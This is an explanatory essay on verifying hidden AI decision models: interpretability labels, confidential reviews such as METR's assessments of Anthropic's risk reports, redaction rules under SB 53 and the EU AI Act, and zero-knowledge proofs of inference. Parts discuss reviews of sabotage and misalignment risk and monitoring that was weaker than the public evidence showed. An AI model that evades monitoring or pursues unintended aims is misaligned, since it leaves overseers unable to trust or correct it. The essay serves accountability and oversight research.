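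*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. That accuracy is impressive, but random text may be too easy a comparison for a legal dispute. The label "illness" would separate medical letters from random text very well. The claimant with arthritis needs to know whether the label should be "short-term illness", and only a comparison with letters about lasting illness could establish that.

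Anthropic published related findings in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. An agency that disclosed that description would report a real finding about the neuron but omit its effect.

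The critics' paper *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Any explanation short enough to read will therefore leave out nearly all of the neurons involved. This does not refute the 90% estimate, which the critics plan to test separately, because a calculation can involve many neurons that each have one job.

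What researchers can read from a model also depends on the prompts they use, as testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. For models that process code, *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that a claim that a neuron represents a concept depends on the examples shown to the model and on the arithmetic that combines the responses into one statement. Researchers rarely check how the neuron responds when the same word appears in another role. For the claimant, the equivalent check would use a letter in which "back to normal by Christmas" refers to a bus timetable.

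A disclosed label is therefore a hypothesis produced by a method. One analyst might call a unit "short-term illness" after reading the texts that activate it, while another might call it "refuse" after looking at its output. A third might find no single unit worth naming. The agency's suppression test is more reliable than any of these labels, because the number of approvals after switching the unit off does not depend on its label. However, the analyst still has to choose which unit to switch off, and switching off a neuron is a different intervention from switching off a learned feature.

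### What should accompany an explanation

Before a court or claimant relies on an explanation, the owner should supply:

- the version of the model and the record to which the explanation applies;
- the method, settings and comparison group, with evidence that the owner fixed them before seeing the case;
- a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and the result of testing it on the model;
- the results of other reasonable methods, if any of them would change the main reason;
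- for a label inside the model, evidence of what activates the unit and of what the unit does to the decision;
- the method's error rate on cases where the true reason is known.

The owner can create such cases. The lender could train a small network on invented applicants whose repayment depends only on missed payments, confirm that the network ignores everything else, and count how often the method names the wrong input. If the method were wrong in 12 cases out of 100, a court would know to treat it with caution. The error rate could well be higher for a large model, because its reasoning is more complex.

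How much testing an explanation needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. The claimant with arthritis can act on a fairly uncertain explanation, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary letter from her doctor. A court that accepts an explanation as proof that an agency did not discriminate could leave thousands of people with no remedy if the explanation is false. In that case the owner's test results are not enough, and someone independent has to repeat the tests on the model that made the decision.

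## Checking a hidden model: confidential inspection and cryptographic proof

To repeat those tests, an independent examiner needs access to a model that its owner won't publish. The owner can let a reviewer inspect the model in confidence, or keep the model private and supply a cryptographic proof that a particular statement about it is true. A reviewer can investigate open-ended questions, such as whether the owner's monitoring works, but outsiders have to trust the reviewer's answers. Anyone can check a proof, but it covers only that one statement.

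### What reviewers can see

The best-documented inspections of closed models concern catastrophic risks, not decisions about individuals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's models and risk reports under several sets of terms.

In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly by sending it tasks (METR, 2026). The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had completed. The results gave a lower bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to reveal its limits.

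For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could also read the model's reasoning text for ten business days. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and put forward a staff member for an interview. METR's assessment therefore depended mostly on evidence from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Documents let a reviewer test the company's argument as well as its model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. METR (May 2026) reviewed a later report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer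 as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

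| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can test | What the reviewer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | How the model behaves on chosen cases | The model's limits, and its behaviour on cases nobody tried |
| Queries, reasoning text and answers from staff | Whether the company's account fits the model's behaviour | Mistakes in the company's own figures |
| The private report and supporting documents | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the public version is fair | Anything the company left out of the documents |
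| Employee-like access | Whether safeguards work in practice as the company describes them | Problems that the company has not recorded and the reviewers have no time to look for |

An examiner checking the arthritis claimant's refusal would need to be able to switch off an internal feature and run the model again to repeat the agency's suppression test. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe would allow this without giving the examiner a copy of the weights.

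### What the public version left out

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely, as of July, to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the private report, without the new employee-like access. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

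Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, and did neither. The case is good evidence that redactions can hide facts that matter to a conclusion. But readers can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was, because they still haven't seen the examples.

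Employee-like access did not lead to fuller publication. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

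It is not entirely clear what Anthropic can redact from METR's publications. Syzov quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR, however, writes that for the November assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Both accounts say METR may tell readers that redactions affected its findings.

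A reviewer can also correct a misleading summary without revealing the secret behind it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

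A benefits agency could use the same arrangement. A reviewer might read 200 refusals in full and report that 30 of them were based on a misread doctor's letter. The public would learn about a serious fault without seeing anyone's medical records or the model's weights.

### Redaction in California, inspection in Europe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines redacted publication with confidential reports to the state. Developers of the most capable models must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

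The statute requires a developer that redacts information to describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. "We removed 12 pages on training methods because competitors could copy them" would probably be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

State officials receive some information that the public does not. As Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services catastrophic risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, gives the deadline for incident reports as 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature,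 the governor and other agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts these reports from public records requests.

The main weakness is that nobody has to compare the redacted version with the original. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and the stored original helps only if the state investigates. A company withholding a trade secret from someone like CK, the Austrian phone customer, must instead submit it to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

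Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could cover a neural network's weights. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

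Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can therefore inspect a model without ending its owner's trade secret protection.

These two laws are better models for supervising a developer than for hearing an appeal. Neither would have helped Loomis, because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks and Article 92 gives a person no right to have the Commission examine a decision about them.

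### Committing to a rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law-journal article by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, proposed using cryptography to check automated decisions without publishing the rule behind them. They wanted to establish "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision-maker fixed the rule before seeing the cases and applied it to everyone.

The first step is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The invented lender could make one as follows:

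1. It writes down its four secret numbers (40, −8, 2 and 0.5) and adds a long random number.
2. It puts them all through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters.
3. It publishes the string before it scores any applicants.
4. If a dispute arises, it shows the numbers to a judge, who repeats the second step and checks that the string is the same.

The lender can't secretly change −8 to −10 afterwards, because it would have to find another set of numbers that produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The random number stops a rival from guessing the secret. Without it, if each of the four numbers had 1,000 plausible values, a computer could hash all trillion combinations and look for a match.

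A commitment can be useful even if nobody opens it. If Idaho had committed to its Medicaid budget formula, it would have had to publish a new string when it changed the formula in July 2011. People whose budgets fell would have known that the method had changed, though not how. An expert working under a protective order could also use the string to confirm that the owner had handed over the committed model rather than a cleaned-up version.

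### Proving that the committed model made the decision

The second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For the refused applicant, the statement would be: "We know four numbers that match our published string, and they give your record a score below 30." Systems differ in the details, but many work roughly like this:

1. The lender breaks the calculation into small equations, such as −8 × 3 = −24 and 2 × 3 = 6. It adds equations for the hash, which tie the calculation to the published string.
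2. It encodes all the values as polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1. The encoding ensures that every small equation is correct only if one large equation between polynomials holds for all values of *x*.
3. It commits to the polynomials so that it can't adjust them later.
4. A hash of those commitments picks a random value of *x*, and the lender shows that the large equation holds there.
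5. The lender mixes in random numbers throughout, so that the values it reveals give away nothing about the weights.

One random check almost always exposes a false equation because two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their highest power of *x*. If that power is a million and the hash picks from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false equation would pass with a probability below 1 in 10³². This is why checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation.

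The proof hides the weights, but the statement it proves can still leak them. If the lender proved each applicant's exact score, four applicants could pool their scores to recover the formula. Proving only that a score was below 30 reveals no more than the refusal does.

### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

The same method can prove that an explanation is correct. A lender that had committed to its weights and to the typical applicant's record could prove that missed payments lowered the refused applicant's score by 16 points and her address lowered it by 4. It could not produce a valid proof for the false letter, which swapped those figures.

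Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built two systems of this kind for more complex models. *FairProof* (2024) certifies how far another person's ordinary inputs can differ from a particular applicant's, whatever that person's sex or race, before a neural network might decide differently. The owner then proves that it calculated this distance correctly from the committed weights. The researchers tested the system on small networks that used income and credit data.

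*ExpProof* (2025) covers explanations made with LIME, which runs the model on many records close to the applicant's and fits a simple formula to the outputs. A dishonest owner could invent the outputs or choose convenient records. The owner therefore has to prove that it sampled the records as the method requires, that the committed model produced each output, and that the formula fits them. For small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and was about 13 kilobytes.

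ExpProof partly answers Bordt and colleagues, who argued that explanations fail when the owner and the affected person are opponents. It stops the owner from lying about how an explanation was calculated, but the owner can still choose LIME to avoid a method that would produce a more embarrassing explanation.

### From small networks to 400 billion weights

Language models need far more calculation. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a full run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 300-token refusal letter would take twelve and a half hours. The preprint does not describe its experimental setup, so the figure is only a rough guide. In February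 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

Anthropic and outside collaborators released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model the provider claims to be running rather than a cheaper substitute. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the work of proving grows with the number used.

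Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads 6.5 megabytes once, plus one proof per request, and can check a proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports speeds on one H100 chip of about 17 tokens per second for a single request and 111 for a batch of 24.

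| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Small neural networks, with a LIME explanation | At most about 1.5 minutes | About 13 kilobytes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one run | Under 200 kilobytes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | About 59 seconds for one request of 1,024 tokens, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 18.78 megabytes |

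The number of weights is therefore no longer the main obstacle, although developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't make an exact comparison. Text length is a more serious problem. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and the arthritis claimant's file might have 5,000. Attestable, a company that announced its own system in August, gives a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze, but calls its results early. Today's leading models can read far more than that.

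Cost is the other obstacle. Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. If running the model on a claim cost 5 cents, a proof would add between $3.60 and $4.70. An agency could easily pay that for a contested refusal, though a chatbot company could hardly pay it for every reply. FlashProve produces its proofs after the replies, so an agency could wait until someone appealed, provided it had committed to the model beforehand and kept the exact input. It would also have to run the model so that the same input always gives the same result, because tiny rounding differences can change the next word.

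Proving the claimant's whole note would take longer. The agency based it on 260 runs of the model: 20 on the original papers, 20 without the doctor's sentence, 20 with the "short-term illness" feature switched off, and 200 with other features switched off. At 5,000 tokens a run, that is 1.3 million tokens, or about 3.3 hours on one chip at FlashProve's batch speed. This estimate is optimistic because longer texts take more work per token. Someone would also first have to extend FlashProve to handle longer files and altered features.

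The agency could also cheat with valid proofs. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the agency could run the model 100 times and prove only the 20 results it liked. Kroll and his co-authors addressed a similar problem in lotteries. In their method, the decision-maker commits to a secret number in advance and later combines it with a public random number that it could not have predicted. Here, the combined number would fix the random choices in all 20 runs, so the agency could not pick among results.

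### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a particular calculation gave a particular result, but not that the inputs were right. Northpointe could have produced a valid proof of Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score even though someone had entered wrong information about him.

A proof also does not show that the rule is lawful or sensible. Kroll and his co-authors recognised that a decision-maker can apply a bad rule the same way every time. The vendor of Arkansas's home-care software could have committed to its faulty program and proved that every result came from it. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the program with the regulation it is meant to apply.

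A proof also can't establish that the explanation method is sound. The lender could prove that it correctly computed its misleading comparison with other refused applicants just as easily as a fair one. An agency could prove how many approvals followed when it switched off an internal feature, but not that "short-term illness" was the right label for that feature. The faithfulness tests in the previous section are still necessary.

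Inspection can supply much of what a proof lacks, but without a proof, an agency could show the reviewer one model and use another. The report of the *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proving which version of a model is running would let an auditor or user know whether outsiders evaluated that version. For example, a reviewer could test an agency's benefits model for errors and publish the results next to the model's commitment. When the agency refused a claim, its proof would refer to the same commitment, so the claimant would know that the reviewer's error rates applied to the model used to decide her claim.

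### The assumptions behind the proofs

Cryptographers can show that anyone who could forge a proof in these systems could also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard, but they can't prove that the systems are unbreakable. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and in particular on the difficulty of finding two inputs that give the same output. Razzaq reports that Anthropic says this should also protect it against quantum computers. FairProof, ExpProof and zkLLM use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break. An owner with such a machine could forge these proofs, so a court should treat an old one as permanent evidence only if it can confirm when the owner made it.

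In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It does not affect any of these four systems, because they rely on hash functions and elliptic curves, which rest on different problems. Some other proof systems use structured lattices, and their designers will have to check whether the algorithm applies to the problems they chose.

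Mistakes in the software may be a more immediate danger. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that its protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and a person has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been machine-checked. An error there could leak information about the weights, though it could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

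### Whom the affected person has to trust

Both methods require the claimant to trust people she has never met. With an inspection, she depends on the reviewer's honesty and skill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

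The last point is the strongest. METR's ties to Anthropic have evidently not stopped it from repeatedly publishing criticism of the company, including its view that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold. But outsiders can't tell what a reviewer with weaker ties would have found, and a company that disliked the criticism could end the reviewer's access. The Commission's powers under the AI Act do not depend on the company's goodwill. For an individual decision, a court can let the affected person's side choose the expert, as the parole applicants chose Rudin despite Northpointe's objection.

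The claimant almost certainly can't follow the mathematics of a cryptographic proof, but she doesn't have to rely on a reviewer the agency picked. Her lawyer, a university or an advice centre could run the verifier without the agency's permission, and one competent critic who found a flaw could warn everyone. That makes a proof more trustworthy than a private assurance on the narrow question of whether the committed model produced the result. But if she thinks the agency misread her doctor's letter, she still needs a person to read it.
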